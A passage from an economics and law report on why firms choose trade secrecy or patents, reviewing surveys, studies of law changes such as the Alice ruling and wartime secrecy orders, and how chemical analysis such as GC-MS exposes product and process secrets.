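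The German result bears on whether firms keep their biggest inventions secret, as Anton and Yao expect, or patent them, as competing models predict. Results from other surveys are mixed. Hall and colleagues report that Canadian manufacturers with innovations that were new to the world relied more on patents than on secrecy. A French study cited by Crass and colleagues found that firms patented smaller innovations and hid larger ones, but its sample was very small. If many firms patent one part of an important invention and hide another, surveys that make them choose between the two will produce conflicting answers.

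### Software firms and small firms

The Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys covered only manufacturers. The surveyed firms closest to software companies were makers of computers and communications equipment, which sell hardware.

Some of the best survey evidence on software comes from the Berkeley Patent Survey of 2008, which covered about 1,300 American high-technology companies founded since 1998. Hall and colleagues report that the software companies largely avoided the patent system and considered lead time the most important way to profit from an innovation. The companies said patents were of little use because enforcing one would cost too much and competitors could easily design around it. Patents were vital to biotechnology companies, which resemble drug makers.

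When they left an invention unpatented, biotechnology companies worried more about what the published patent would reveal than about its cost, while software companies worried more about cost. A software company's concern about cost is therefore not evidence that its methods are safe to publish. Hall and colleagues suggest that biotechnology companies think more about disclosure because they apply for patents, which software companies mostly don't.

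Levine and Sichelman (2018), in *Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets?*, used the Berkeley survey to look more closely at secrecy. They conclude that secrecy may do more for a young company than prolong its head start, which is commonly seen as its main benefit. A start-up can license a secret much as it would a patent, and secrecy sometimes replaces a patent and sometimes accompanies one. They also note that a start-up might avoid secrecy because it may have to explain its idea to investors or may depend on open-source software, whose developers share their code.

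The National Science Foundation and the Census Bureau sampled a broader range of firms in their business survey, which began with data for 2008. Among American firms that did research and development, 67 percent rated trade secrets as somewhat or very important, compared with 50 percent for copyright and 41 percent for ordinary patents. Among all firms, the figures were only 14 percent for trade secrets and 5 percent for patents, since most firms have little to protect. More than 60 percent of research-performing companies in basic chemicals applied for a patent that year, compared with 21 percent across all industries.

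British surveys from 1998 to 2006 give a similar ranking. Among firms that had recently innovated, 45 percent rated secrecy as of medium or high importance, and 26 percent gave patents that rating. Hall and colleagues matched the British answers to patent records and found that only about 4 percent of innovative firms had applied for a patent.

Small firms tend to use every method of protection less. Searle reports that 59 percent of large British firms used secrecy, compared with 28 percent of small ones. Among firms that patented, 82 percent used secrecy, which again suggests that firms often use the two methods together. Searle notes that many small firms know little about intellectual property and may therefore underreport their use of secrecy. They may have secrets without thinking of them as trade secrets.

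### Ratings, behaviour and the word "secrecy"

Managers' opinions of a protection method are a poor guide to how often their firms use it. In a survey of small Finnish companies, 25 percent named patents as the most important form of protection and 15 percent named secrecy, but 62 percent said they relied on secrecy and only 16 percent patented. Large German firms use secrecy more often than patents but rate patents as more effective, while small German firms rate secrecy as more effective.

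Electronics firms do the opposite of the Finnish companies. They rate patents poorly but apply for them anyway. Semiconductor laboratories in the Carnegie Mellon survey thought patents effective for 27 percent of their product innovations but sought patents on 49 percent. A modern chip contains many inventions owned by different companies, and a firm with its own patents can trade them for permission to use the rest. Of the computer makers that applied for product patents, 80 percent did so partly to use them in negotiations, compared with 29 percent in basic chemicals. A firm that rates patents poorly has therefore not necessarily chosen secrecy instead.

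Mansfield asked roughly 100 American manufacturers what share of their inventions they would not have developed or introduced without patent protection. Hall and colleagues report that the share was 30 percent or more in drugs and chemicals and practically zero in electrical and office equipment. Even in the industries where patents made little difference, firms patented about two-thirds of their patentable inventions.

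The answers also depend on who is asked. Most surveys go to research managers, who complain that patents disclose too much. In a survey of senior patent lawyers at American companies, the lawyers did not share that complaint. Half of them called patents their company's most valuable intellectual property, and only 12 percent chose trade secrets. Neither group is impartial, because lawyers spend much of their time on patents and research managers may underestimate what a patent is worth in a dispute.

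"Secrecy" is even less precise than "patent". Almost every firm keeps an invention secret while developing it. Cohen and colleagues assumed that managers would count only innovations for which secrecy had mattered a good deal, and thought the Japanese answers and the earlier Yale answers supported this. In a survey for the European Commission that Searle describes, firms most often protected bids and contracts, customer and supplier lists, and financial plans as trade secrets. Managers can give the same answer about secrecy whether they have a customer list or a catalyst recipe in mind.

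In Britain, 55 percent of firms that had introduced only new products used secrecy, compared with 44 percent of firms that had introduced only new processes. This may be because the figures count firms that use secrecy for any purpose, and a firm that sells new products has launch plans, prices and customers to protect as well as technology. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that secrecy suits processes better.

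Searle notes that many firms are also reluctant to describe their secrecy policies, or even to admit that they have secrets, in case this helps a competitor. A single survey cannot show what a firm would have done under different conditions, so economists also compare firms before and after changes in trade secret law.

### How soon rivals learn, and what copying costs

Levin and colleagues also asked how firms learn about a rival's technology. Firms' own research scored highest, at 5.0 out of 7 for products and 4.8 for processes. Reverse engineering scored 4.8 and 4.1. Hiring the rival's researchers and reading its patents each scored about 4 for both. A chemical firm that hides its plant therefore blocks only one of the ways others might learn about its process.

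Knowledge about products spreads quickly. Levin and colleagues report that Mansfield (1985) found that in nine of ten industries the typical manager expected rivals to know how a new product worked within six to twelve months. Copying a major innovation takes longer, one to three years in the typical industry in the Yale survey, although rivals often copied an ordinary unpatented one within a year. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but together they suggest that an innovator keeps part of its lead on a major product after competitors learn how it works.

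Respondents in only 2 of the 129 industries in the Yale survey typically expected rivals to need more than five years to duplicate a major unpatented process, and those in another 4 typically thought timely duplication impossible. The chemical secret with an average life of 20 years in the previous section's worked example would therefore be unusual. However, an industry's typical answer is a poor guide to how long its best-kept secret lasts, and duplication here includes rivals reaching the same result by their own method.

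In 57 of 127 industries, duplicating a major unpatented process would cost more than 75 percent of the innovator's research budget. For an ordinary unpatented process, this was true in only 18 industries. The figures for unpatented products were similar, at 51 industries for major products and 20 for ordinary ones. The similarity is surprising if processes are much easier to hide than products, but the survey question, like Mansfield's measure of imitation cost, did not separate the cost of finding out how an innovation works from the cost of making a working copy.

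In the typical industry, executives thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation and only six to ten could duplicate an ordinary one. No software sellers took part, so the survey provides no estimate of how many firms could copy a program or what it would cost them.

Patents raise the cost of imitation far more in chemicals than in electronics. Mansfield and his co-workers put the increase at 30 percentage points of the innovator's cost for drugs, 20 for chemicals and 7 for electronics. The Yale answers imply about 40 points for drugs, 25 to 30 for chemicals and 7 to 15 for semiconductors, computers and communications equipment. For some kinds of innovation, as many as 14 industries reported that patents made copying cheaper or faster. Many of these industries also complained that patents disclose too much.

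Some products are expensive to copy even without a patent. Makers of guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery gave patents low scores but still expected imitators to spend a great deal. Levin and colleagues think this is because the products are complicated, so even a rival who had one would need a long time to work out how to build another.

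## Statistical studies of firms when copying became easier or the law changed

An industry might patent heavily because rivals can take its products apart, or because of its size, its customers or its lawyers' habits. Economists can't separate these explanations with surveys, so they look for a sudden change, such as a new law, a court ruling or a scientific discovery, that affected some firms but not similar ones.

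The usual method is a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose that firms in one state file 100 patent applications a year before a new trade secret law and 90 afterwards, while firms in a state without a new law go from 100 to 105. If applications in the first state would also have risen by 5 without the law, the law's estimated effect is a fall of 15. This assumes that the two groups were following the same trend before the change and that nothing else affected only one of them at the same time. It also assumes that the change was not a response to what firms were already doing, as it would be if legislators strengthened trade secret law because local firms had lost interest in patents.

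Secrets leave no public record, so most researchers count patents and read a fall in patents as a sign that firms are keeping more inventions secret. A fall could also mean that firms are inventing less.

### World's fairs and the periodic table

Moser made up for the missing record with the catalogues of four world's fairs, held in London (1851), Philadelphia (1876), Chicago (1893) and San Francisco (1915). Inventors showed their work there with or without a patent, and in 1851 local committees chose exhibits for novelty and usefulness. The London data cover all 6,377 British and 550 American exhibits. British catalogue entries mention patents, and Moser matched American exhibitors to patent records. The prizes awarded by juries provide a measure of quality.

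| Percentage of 1851 exhibits with a patent | British | British prize-winners | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Textiles | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Food processing | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Agricultural machinery | 20 | 41 | 37 |
| Engines | 25 | 39 | 42 |
| Manufacturing machinery | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| All industries | 11 | 16 | 15 |

Patenting rates differed much less between Britain and the United States than between industries, although a British patent could cost 37,000 dollars in fees and an American one about 618 (both in 2000 dollars). Despite the low American fees, American chemical makers had no patents on their 32 exhibits. *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation* (Moser 2015), a later summary, gives a rate of 20 percent for British manufacturing machinery, which is the earlier paper's figure for agricultural machinery. The rate for chemicals is far below that for either kind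 of machinery.

Inventors patented prize-winning exhibits more often than ordinary ones in every industry in the table, whereas Anton and Yao expect firms to hide their best inventions. The gap was wide in machinery and narrow in chemicals, as Moser's inequality implies.

Some inventors who relied on secrecy may have stayed away from a public exhibition. Others showed samples of what a machine produced instead of the machine itself. If many stayed away, the true share of innovations that were patented was lower than 11 percent.

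Machines were hard to keep secret. In 1850 Isaac Singer took 11 days to reverse-engineer a rival's sewing machine. Thomas Hancock hid a machine for recycling rubber scraps for 12 years and made his workers swear an oath of silence, but competitors copied it almost immediately after the secret came out in 1832. Dyes were easier to keep secret. European dyers grew the madder plant but could not match the bright, colorfast red that Asian dyers got from it, in a process of about 30 steps that included soaking yarn in rancid oil and sheep dung.

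Chemical analysis then improved. Equipment invented by the German chemist Justus Liebig cut the time an analysis took from weeks or months to days. In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table, which orders the elements so that their properties recur in a regular pattern. If chemical inventors had done without patents because they relied on secrecy, they should then have started applying for them.

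American exhibitors had patented none of their chemical innovations in 1851, 2 percent in 1876 (about 3 of 139 exhibits), 16 percent in 1893 (about 10 of 63) and 18 percent in 1915 (about 16 of 90). These numbers are small, and the later figures cover only chemicals, so on their own they can't show whether patenting also rose in other industries. The published version, *Innovation without Patents* (Moser, 2012), uses a difference-in-differences comparison and still finds a significant shift towards patents in chemicals.

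Other changes could have contributed. Companies made up 15 percent of American chemical exhibitors at the first fair and 85 percent at the last, and a company may patent more readily than a lone inventor. The effect of Mendeleev's table is also hard to separate from that of the wider advance in chemistry, which was already under way when he published it in 1869. Two German chemists synthesised alizarin, a key component of madder red, that same year.

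*Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) raises a more basic objection. The periodic table helped rivals analyse a chemical, but it also helped inventors describe one precisely enough to patent it. For example, when Adolf von Baeyer patented a material for artificial indigo in the United States in 1881, he could specify the compound's exact structure. In terms of Moser's inequality, easier analysis lowers the share of profit that secrecy preserves, and clearer description raises the share that a patent preserves. Both effects lead to more patents, and the exhibition records cannot distinguish between them.

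This limits how far evidence from the fairs applies to algorithms. Better tools for studying a program or its outputs shorten the life of a secret, much as chemical analysis did, but they do not make the algorithm easier to patent. A software firm that loses its secrecy may have no good patent to turn to, so it could respond quite differently from the dye makers.

### Stronger trade secret laws

American states traditionally left trade secrets to judge-made law, and some had little such law. In 1979 a national body that drafts model legislation published the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and by 2018 every state except New York and North Carolina had adopted it. The Act dropped the requirement that a secret be in continuous business use, and it made acquiring a secret improperly a wrong in itself, even if the person never used it. States adopted it in different years, so researchers can compare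 firms already under the new law with firms still under the old one.

Png scored each state's trade secret protection from 0 to 1 on six features of the law. For 793 companies between 1984 and 1999, Png then calculated how much the Act had strengthened protection in the states where each company did its research.

In the theory behind the test, stronger secrecy law has two opposite effects on the number of patents. A product contains many technologies, and a competitor must overcome every patent and every secret to copy it. Stronger secrecy law lets a firm patent fewer of the technologies in each product. It also makes products more profitable, so the firm launches more of them, and each brings some new patents.

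A simple comparison showed that patent applications fell by about 7 percent when states strengthened trade secret protection through the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Because states might have adopted the Act for reasons connected with patenting, Png used their adoption of three other model laws, on the definition of death, federal liens and fraudulent transfers of money, to predict how much they strengthened protection. A state that adopts one model law tends to adopt others, and a legal definition of death has no bearing on patents. Using only the differences between states that these laws predict, Png estimated that the average strengthening of protection reduced patent applications by 38.6 percent after one year, 33 percent after two, 25 percent after three and 6 percent after five. From the third year on, the estimates were not statistically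 distinguishable from zero. Png thinks the effect shrank because firms can switch to secrecy quickly but need longer to bring out additional products.

The estimates of 7 and 39 percent are uncomfortably far apart. Png notes that the second method gives more weight to companies with laboratories in states such as Illinois, which adopted several of the model laws at about the same time, and less weight to those in California. When Png kept only the 193 companies that existed throughout the period, the effect was 40 percent smaller and imprecise. Other researchers whom Png cites also found less patenting after the Act, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

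The average also hides large differences between firms:

- Companies with above-median profit margins cut their applications by 48 percent. For the rest the estimate was 4 percent and indistinguishable from zero.
- Where courts were less willing to enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor, the fall was 70 percent, against 1 percent elsewhere. Trade secret law seems to matter most when employees can easily leave.
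- In pharmaceuticals, applications rose by about 26 percent. Png suggests that rivals can analyse a drug but struggle to invent around its patent, so drug firms had little reason to replace patents with secrecy and mainly launched more products.
- In electronic components, which include semiconductors, applications fell by 88 percent. This figure comes from 64 companies and is hard to take literally, because chip makers patent heavily in order to have something to bargain with.

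In *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, Ganglmair and Reimers (2019) asked which inventions firms stopped patenting. In the 2024 version, they studied about 1.45 million American patents filed from 1976 to 2008, keeping only those whose American inventors and owners were all in one state. They counted a patent as a process patent if at least one of its independent claims described a process, and 47 percent of the patents met this definition.

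Within a given field of technology, the average strengthening of state trade secrecy law reduced process patents by about 5 percent and product patents by 0.6 percent, though the fall in product patents was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A method better suited to fields with few patents gives larger falls, of roughly 11 percent for process patents and 3 percent for product patents. This fits the surveys, in which managers reported a preference for keeping processes secret.

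Ganglmair and Reimers checked in several ways whether the Act caused the change in the share of process patents. Patenting followed no particular trend in the years before a state adopted the Act. When they pretended that each state had adopted it one, two, three or four years earlier than it did, the effect disappeared.

The two studies disagree in some respects. The effect Png found fades within five years, whereas Ganglmair and Reimers found that total patenting kept declining after adoption. Png found the largest fall in electronics. Ganglmair and Reimers found that the shift away from process patents was concentrated in what they call discrete technologies, such as chemicals, drugs and materials, and close to zero in complex ones, such as telecommunications and semiconductors. The samples may account for some of this. Png followed companies listed on the stock market, while Ganglmair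 and Reimers's single-state patents slightly over-represent individual inventors, and small applicants shifted more than large firms. The outcomes also differ, since a company that cuts product and process patents by the same proportion files fewer patents without changing the mix.

Applicants often claim an algorithm as a process, or series of steps. In Ganglmair and Reimers's data, 66 percent of software patents contain a process claim, compared with 40 percent of other patents. Leaving out the software patents hardly changed the result, so it holds for ordinary industrial processes but is weak evidence about software. The reasoning behind it applies to a ranking rule on a company's server but not to one inside software that customers install.

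### Weaker patents on software

In 2014 a Supreme Court decision, *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International*, removed patent protection from much of the software business. The case concerned patents on a computerised scheme for settling financial trades. The justices ruled that a court must first ask whether a patent claims an abstract idea and, if it does, whether anything else in the claim turns that idea into an invention. Carrying out a known idea on a computer is not enough.

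Firms could not easily have prepared for the ruling. The appeals court had split five to five on some of the claims, and the Supreme Court did not define "abstract". Over the next three years patent examiners cited the decision in rejecting more than 33,000 applications. They rejected 36 percent of the applications that firms had filed in 2013 for commerce and data-processing methods.

The *Alice* ruling left existing patents in force but made many of them unlikely to survive a challenge in court. To identify these patents, Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, trained a language model on applications that examiners had rejected under *Alice* and on others that examiners had granted. The model correctly classified about 80 percent of applications that were not in its training data. They then applied it to 642,678 existing patents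 in the affected fields and judged that 111,420 of them, or 17 percent, would probably fail a challenge. They estimate that by 2017 the ruling had reduced the number of new patents by at least 3,237 a year in the 20 technological areas it affected most.

Companies whose patents were more exposed to the ruling applied for fewer new ones, whatever their size. The small ones spent more on research, apparently to replace products that had lost protection. They also faced more competition from start-ups with venture capital, and their profit margins and market values fell. The large ones did not change their research spending. Their sales rose, other firms sued them less often, and they bought fewer companies. Acikalin and colleagues suggest that a large company has less reason to buy a small one when it can use the technology without infringing a patent.

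The small companies also turned to secrecy, referring more often in their annual reports to non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which staff or partners promise to keep information confidential. This evidence is indirect, because a company can write more about such agreements without hiding more of its technology. But it agrees with what the models predict when patents lose value and secrecy does not.

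The losses of small companies can be reconciled with the Berkeley survey, in which software start-ups called patents of little use, because the two groups differ. Acikalin and colleagues studied publicly traded companies with patent portfolios. The ruling could harm only firms that had patents to lose, so a web company that had always kept its ranking rule on its own servers lost nothing.

Studies also disagree somewhat about which firms benefited. *Essay on Innovation and Finance* (Jurek, 2023), a Berkeley doctoral thesis, used the same ruling and found that large affected firms created fewer jobs and opened fewer new establishments. It found no effect on the entry of new firms. Affected firms also shifted towards improving their existing products.

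*Alice* is the episode most directly relevant to algorithms, and courts have since applied the same test to patents on machine learning. But the ruling changed only the law, and copying a program took as much work in 2015 as in 2013. It is therefore evidence of how firms react to losing a legal barrier, but offers little evidence of how they react when reverse engineering gets easier. Acikalin and colleagues did not measure whether companies published more once they could no longer patent. A trade press article, *AI an opportunity, risk for US trade secret protection* (Robertson, 2025), reports that many companies are protecting their AI inventions as trade secrets.

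### How rivals respond to secrecy

How hard rivals look for a secret may depend on how much its owner hides. This is difficult to test because researchers usually cannot observe reverse engineering.

In a preliminary draft, *Reverse Engineering Innovation When Peers Possess Trade Secrets*, Dyer and Oh (2025) used retail purchases as a proxy for reverse engineering. A company that wants to take a competitor's product apart has to buy one first, and its staff will often buy it nearby. Dyer and Oh therefore searched Nielsen's retail scanner records for unusually high purchases of competitors' products around company headquarters, compared with purchases of the same products elsewhere. When they checked this measure, they found that high purchases tended to come before the company launched products and filed patents that resembled its competitors', and before the competitors' profit margins fell.

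Dyer and Oh used 75,963 observations, each covering one firm in one year between 2006 and 2020. They measured secrecy by the share of a firm's competitors that mention trade secrets in their public filings. A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this measure was associated with a 9.7 percent increase in suspicious purchases. Firms made fewer such purchases when their competitors relied more on patents. Purchases of unrelated products showed no similar pattern.

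Causation could run the other way, since companies that suffer a lot of copying may be the ones that write about trade secrets. Dyer and Oh therefore studied the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which gave trade secrets federal protection. The change mattered most for companies based in New York and Massachusetts, because those states had not adopted the uniform state law. Those companies then mentioned trade secrets about 8.5 percent more often. Among firms with many competitors in the two states, suspicious purchases rose by 12 percent, again comparing the 75th percentile with the 25th.

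The link was also stronger when tariff cuts had increased foreign competition, and when many competitors were in states whose courts could stop employees from joining a rival on the ground that they would inevitably disclose secrets. Competitors that can't hire the people who know a secret have more reason to study the product.

Secrecy may thus provoke some of the copying it is meant to prevent, at least for goods sold in shops. The measure relies on a guess about motives, because employees also buy competitors' products for ordinary reasons. Retail scanners also do not record sales of industrial chemicals, business software or access to a server. Rivals cannot buy the web company's ranking rule in a shop, and the purchase data cannot be used to estimate how often they probe such a rule with test queries.

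### What secrecy costs other inventors

Other researchers also cannot build on a hidden invention. Firms choose which inventions to hide, so comparing secret inventions with published ones would mix the effect of secrecy with the firms' reasons for choosing it. During the Second World War, however, the American government chose which inventions to keep secret.

From 1940 the U.S. patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm national defence. The order suspended the application, and the penalties for disobeying came to include up to two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts more than 11,000 orders, on roughly one in 25 applications. They covered areas including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

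Officials chose important inventions for secrecy orders, and the patents on them later received over one and a half times as many citations as others from the same field and year. Gross therefore compared secret patents with one another. An order delayed a patent filed in 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but hardly delayed one filed in 1945. Patents that stayed secret for longer received fewer citations from later patents, which Gross attributes to follow-on inventions that nobody made. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that in an early version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940. Patent examiners added most citations at that time, so citations show that two inventions are closely related, but not that one inventor had read the other's patent.

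Firms with a high share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without government research contracts. Gross could not tell from patent records alone whether firms stopped inventing in those fields or only stopped patenting. He thinks they more likely stopped inventing, because large firms should have reacted more if firms had merely switched to trade secrets.

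Gross searched catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont to see whether secrecy also kept products off the market. He looked for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from the 1944 and 1946 editions, while about 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared. By 1949 there was no significant difference. The orders did keep the inventions secret, since the new terms rarely appeared in books or other patents until after the war.

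A wartime secrecy order was harsher than a trade secret because it stopped the owner from selling the invention to the public. A company that keeps its catalyst recipe secret can still sell the chemical. The fall in firms' own inventive activity is therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary secrecy, including for algorithms. The loss of follow-on work applies more generally, because it depends mainly on other inventors not knowing the result. That loss might be larger for an algorithm than for a chemical process, since a programmer who reads about a new method can start improving it at once, without a plant.

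More recent studies examine a reform in the opposite direction, the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999. Before the Act, the U.S. patent office kept an application confidential until it granted the patent. The Act introduced publication before grant, generally 18 months after filing. Ganglmair and Reimers report that Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) found that knowledge and ideas then spread faster, and that Hegde and Luo (2018) found shorter delays before firms licensed their inventions.

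Some legal scholars doubt that researchers learn much from patents. Gross summarises their argument that most of the information is available elsewhere, that inventors have reasons not to read earlier patents, and that lawyers draft applications to disclose as little as possible. A paper with working code discloses more than a patent drafted this way, so the benefit of earlier patent publication may understate what other researchers gain when a firm publishes an algorithm. The reform also let inventors keep their right to a patent. A firm that publishes an algorithm without a patent gives up that right, and the studies of earlier publication can't show how many firms would be willing to do so.

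Stronger secrecy could still benefit society if it led firms to do enough extra research. Ganglmair and Reimers could not observe the inventions that firms hid, so they simulated the trade-off. In the simulation, some protection for trade secrets increases the total value of innovation, but too much reduces it because later inventors have less to build on. Both effects are larger for processes than for products. The best level of protection rises with the cost of research, so Ganglmair and Reimers expect stronger secrecy law to help chemicals and drugs most and to harm industries where research is cheap. Research that is cheap to copy may still have been expensive to do, as with an algorithm that was hard to find. The results also depend on assumed values, such as a two-thirds chance that later inventors can use a patented invention.

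## Laboratory analysis of chemical products and processes

Chemical analysis has improved a great deal since the periodic table appeared and American inventors began to patent more of their chemicals. A laboratory that can buy a product can now usually identify what it contains. Working out how it was made is much harder, because temperatures, pressures and the order of the steps often leave no clear trace in the product.

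### What goes in and what comes out

Gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, or GC-MS, is the standard way to analyse a mixture of compounds that evaporate. The analyst injects a drop of the sample into a heated inlet, where it turns to vapour, and a stream of gas carries the vapour through a long, thin tube coated on the inside. Compounds that cling to the coating come out later than those that don't. As each one emerges, the mass spectrometer breaks it into electrically charged fragments and records their masses. The result is a chart with roughly one peak per compound and a fragment pattern for each peak, which software compares with a library of known compounds. To measure how much of a compound is present, the analyst compares the size of its peak with that from a known amount of the pure compound. GC-MS can't detect compounds that don't turn to vapour in the inlet.

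High-resolution mass spectrometry weighs molecules so precisely that the mass alone narrows down the chemical formula. This works because atoms do not weigh exact whole numbers. A fluorine atom weighs slightly less than 19 units and a hydrogen atom slightly more than 1, so a molecule full of fluorine is a little lighter than its whole-number mass. The analyst usually separates the sample in a liquid instead of a gas, so the compounds do not have to evaporate. Software proposes formulas from the measured masses. Molecules with the same atoms arranged differently have the same mass, so the analyst also breaks them up and studies the fragments. The most convincing check is to buy the pure compound and see whether it behaves the same way in the instrument.

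X-ray methods suit solids such as metals, pigments and catalysts. In X-ray fluorescence, the beam makes each element in the sample give off X-rays of characteristic energies, which are used to identify the elements and measure their amounts. The method is poor at detecting very light elements. In X-ray diffraction, the regular layers of atoms in a crystal scatter the beam at particular angles. The resulting pattern identifies the crystalline compounds and gives a rough idea of crystal size, but it provides little information about glassy or very finely scattered material.

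These methods would show a rival what a catalyst contains but not how it was made. The iron catalyst for ammonia synthesis, for example, contains small amounts of other metal oxides, but a rival could not tell from a list of them how hot the maker melted the mixture or how it treated the solid afterwards. Catalysts also change during use, so a spent sample can differ from a fresh one. A rival seldom gets either, because the catalyst stays in the plant.

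### Coca-Cola and perfume

In January 2026 Zach Armstrong, who makes chemistry videos on YouTube as LabCoatz, published a recipe for what he called a "chemically-identical replica" of Coca-Cola. *If a YouTuber can reverse-engineer Coke, is your trade secret safe?* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the work took about a year and that Armstrong relied on two other YouTubers with mass spectrometers, one of them a college professor.

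The Analytical Scientist's *Mass Spec Roundup* (2026) describes how Armstrong ran Coca-Cola and his own mixture through GC-MS, then adjusted the mixture and repeated the comparison until the two charts lined up. *Identification of character-impact odorants in a cola-flavored carbonated beverage* (Lorjaroenphon and Cadwallader, 2014) had already reported the concentrations of 30 aroma compounds in a cola, and Armstrong used these values as targets.

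His replicas still lacked the dry, slightly rough feel of the original. He eventually attributed this to missing tannins, which are also found in tea. GC-MS cannot detect them because they do not evaporate. He thinks the tannins in Coca-Cola come from coca leaf extract, and he used wine tannins instead.

McKimm's *Person Claims to Have Perfectly Replicated Coca-Cola After Years of Research* reproduces the final recipe. It starts with 100 millilitres of flavourings, mostly lemon and lime oil, which is enough for 5,000 litres of the drink, or about 0.02 millilitres per litre. A second solution contains caramel colour, phosphoric acid, vanilla, caffeine, glycerin and the tannins.

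"Chemically identical" overstates the result. In the video, Armstrong describes the mass spectra as "nearly identical", and they cover only the compounds that evaporate. In the recipe, he tells readers to add more tannin for more astringency, which suggests he set the amount by taste. Testers said the drink was surprisingly close to Coke, but such comments are weaker evidence than a blind test in which people try to pick out the odd glass.

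Armstrong also matched what is in the drink, but not necessarily the company's ingredients, since different plant oils can supply the same molecules. Dorn notes in *Engineer Attempts to Replicate the Exact Formula for Coca-Cola* that Armstrong had no coca leaves with the cocaine removed. His recipe includes tea tree oil, which American food rules do not class as generally safe to eat, so Coca-Cola is unlikely to use it.

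A finished cola also differs chemically from its ingredients. In *Identification and characterization of potent odorants responsible for typical and storage-induced flavors*, Lorjaroenphon (2012) found that some of the flavour compounds react in the acidic drink and that storage at 40°C changes the aroma noticeably. Measurements therefore depend partly on the bottle's age and storage. Lorjaroenphon rebuilt the aroma from 20 pure compounds at their measured concentrations and had to adjust the mixture before it matched real cola. Testers noticed when five spicy compounds were all missing, but not when only one was. A competitor could therefore get some details wrong and still produce a convincing cola.

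The recipe poses little threat to Coca-Cola because, as Buntz points out, the company is also protected by its brand, its distribution network and the restrictions on importing coca leaf. Makers of less famous mixtures may be more at risk. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, the lawyers Gershenson and Pope (2026) cite Armstrong's work as a sign that rivals may now be able to work out more information about products, which could then lose its legal protection.

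GC-MS works better on perfume than on cola because it needs compounds that evaporate, and a substance has to evaporate before anyone can smell it. Natural ingredients are the hardest part to analyze. An essential oil can contain hundreds of compounds, many of which also occur in other oils. The chart may show a single peak for linalool, a floral-smelling compound, and the analyst has to work out how much came from lavender, how much from bergamot and how much the perfumer added in pure form. Peaks also overlap, and some compounds smell strong in amounts too small for the instrument to detect. Laboratories therefore often have a trained person sniff the gas as it leaves the tube and note any smell that has no visible peak.

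Even a careful reconstruction of a perfume can smell different from the original, perhaps because analysts usually leave out compounds that are too dilute to smell on their own but may still affect the mixture. Fragrance companies also invent and patent aroma molecules that they do not sell to competitors. A rival can identify such a molecule in the perfume but cannot legally make it until the patent expires. A company can therefore patent a new molecule and keep the formula of the perfume that contains it secret.

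### Undisclosed chemicals near factories

Environmental chemists have shown that outsiders can learn a lot about a chemical plant without buying its products. Fluorochemical makers agreed to phase out PFOA, a long-lasting compound used in making nonstick and other fluorine-based plastics, but they disclosed little about its replacements. Regulators receive such details from manufacturers before large-scale production but keep them confidential.

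In *Identification of Novel Perfluoroalkyl Ether Carboxylic Acids (PFECAs) and Sulfonic Acids (PFESAs)*, Strynar, Dagnino and colleagues (2015) sampled the Cape Fear River in North Carolina upstream and downstream of a fluorochemical plant's discharge in summer 2012. Using high-resolution mass spectrometry, they found 77 signals that appeared only downstream, 69 of which had the slightly low masses typical of molecules rich in fluorine. Many of the signals formed families whose members differed by 49.9968 mass units, the mass of one carbon and two fluorine atoms. Such families are common in industrial fluorine chemistry, where one reaction makes chains of several lengths.

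Strynar and colleagues identified 12 new compounds. For one of them, an online search of the formula led to a West Virginia document that allowed DuPont to discharge a new fluorinated compound from another plant. The document listed the substance only as "C3 dimer acid" but included its registry number, which the chemists used to order a pure sample. The sample's mass matched that of the compound in the river to within one part per million. On the five-level scale that chemists use for such identifications, this compound reached the top level. The other 11, which had no such confirmation, were rated probable or tentative.

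C3 dimer acid is a processing aid for making fluorine-based plastics. Analysts can therefore find a secret processing chemical in a plant's wastewater even if the plant's customers never buy it. The river water samples were not enough to determine how much of it the plant used, or at what temperature. The water also contained two compounds related to Nafion, a plastic made at the plant. These were probably breakdown products, so an analyst cannot assume that everything in the waste is an ingredient.

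In a similar search, described in *Nontargeted mass-spectral detection of chloroperfluoropolyether carboxylates in New Jersey soils*, Washington and colleagues (2020) tentatively identified ten related compounds in soils from across the state. At least three of the compounds appeared in every sample. The lighter ones had travelled further, suggesting that they had spread through the air from an industrial source. The Intercept (2020) reported that concentrations fell with distance from a plant owned by the chemical company Solvay, and that one compound was found in a soil sample from New Hampshire, about 280 miles away. Solvay had kept the chemistry confidential, so government scientists had to deduce it from the molecules they found.

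A compound can be hard to study even after it has been identified. Strynar and colleagues note that most of these compounds are not commercially available, which delays research on their toxicity. Solvay had done toxicity studies and given them to New Jersey's environment department, but The Intercept reported in November 2020 that the company had forbidden the department to share the details. The state sued the company that month over the contamination.

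### From the product back to the process

A copier who knows what a product contains still has to work out how to make it. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Key Factor Study for Generic Long-Acting PLGA Microspheres*, tried to do this with Vivitrol, an injection for alcohol and opioid dependence. Its tiny beads of biodegradable polymer release the drug naltrexone over about a month.

The polymer's composition was fairly easy to establish. Hua and colleagues used nuclear magnetic resonance, in which atoms in a strong magnet respond to radio waves in ways that depend on neighbouring atoms. They measured the ratio of the polymer's two building blocks as 72.5 to 27.5, close to the 75 to 25 on the drug's label, and identified the chemical group at the ends of the chains.

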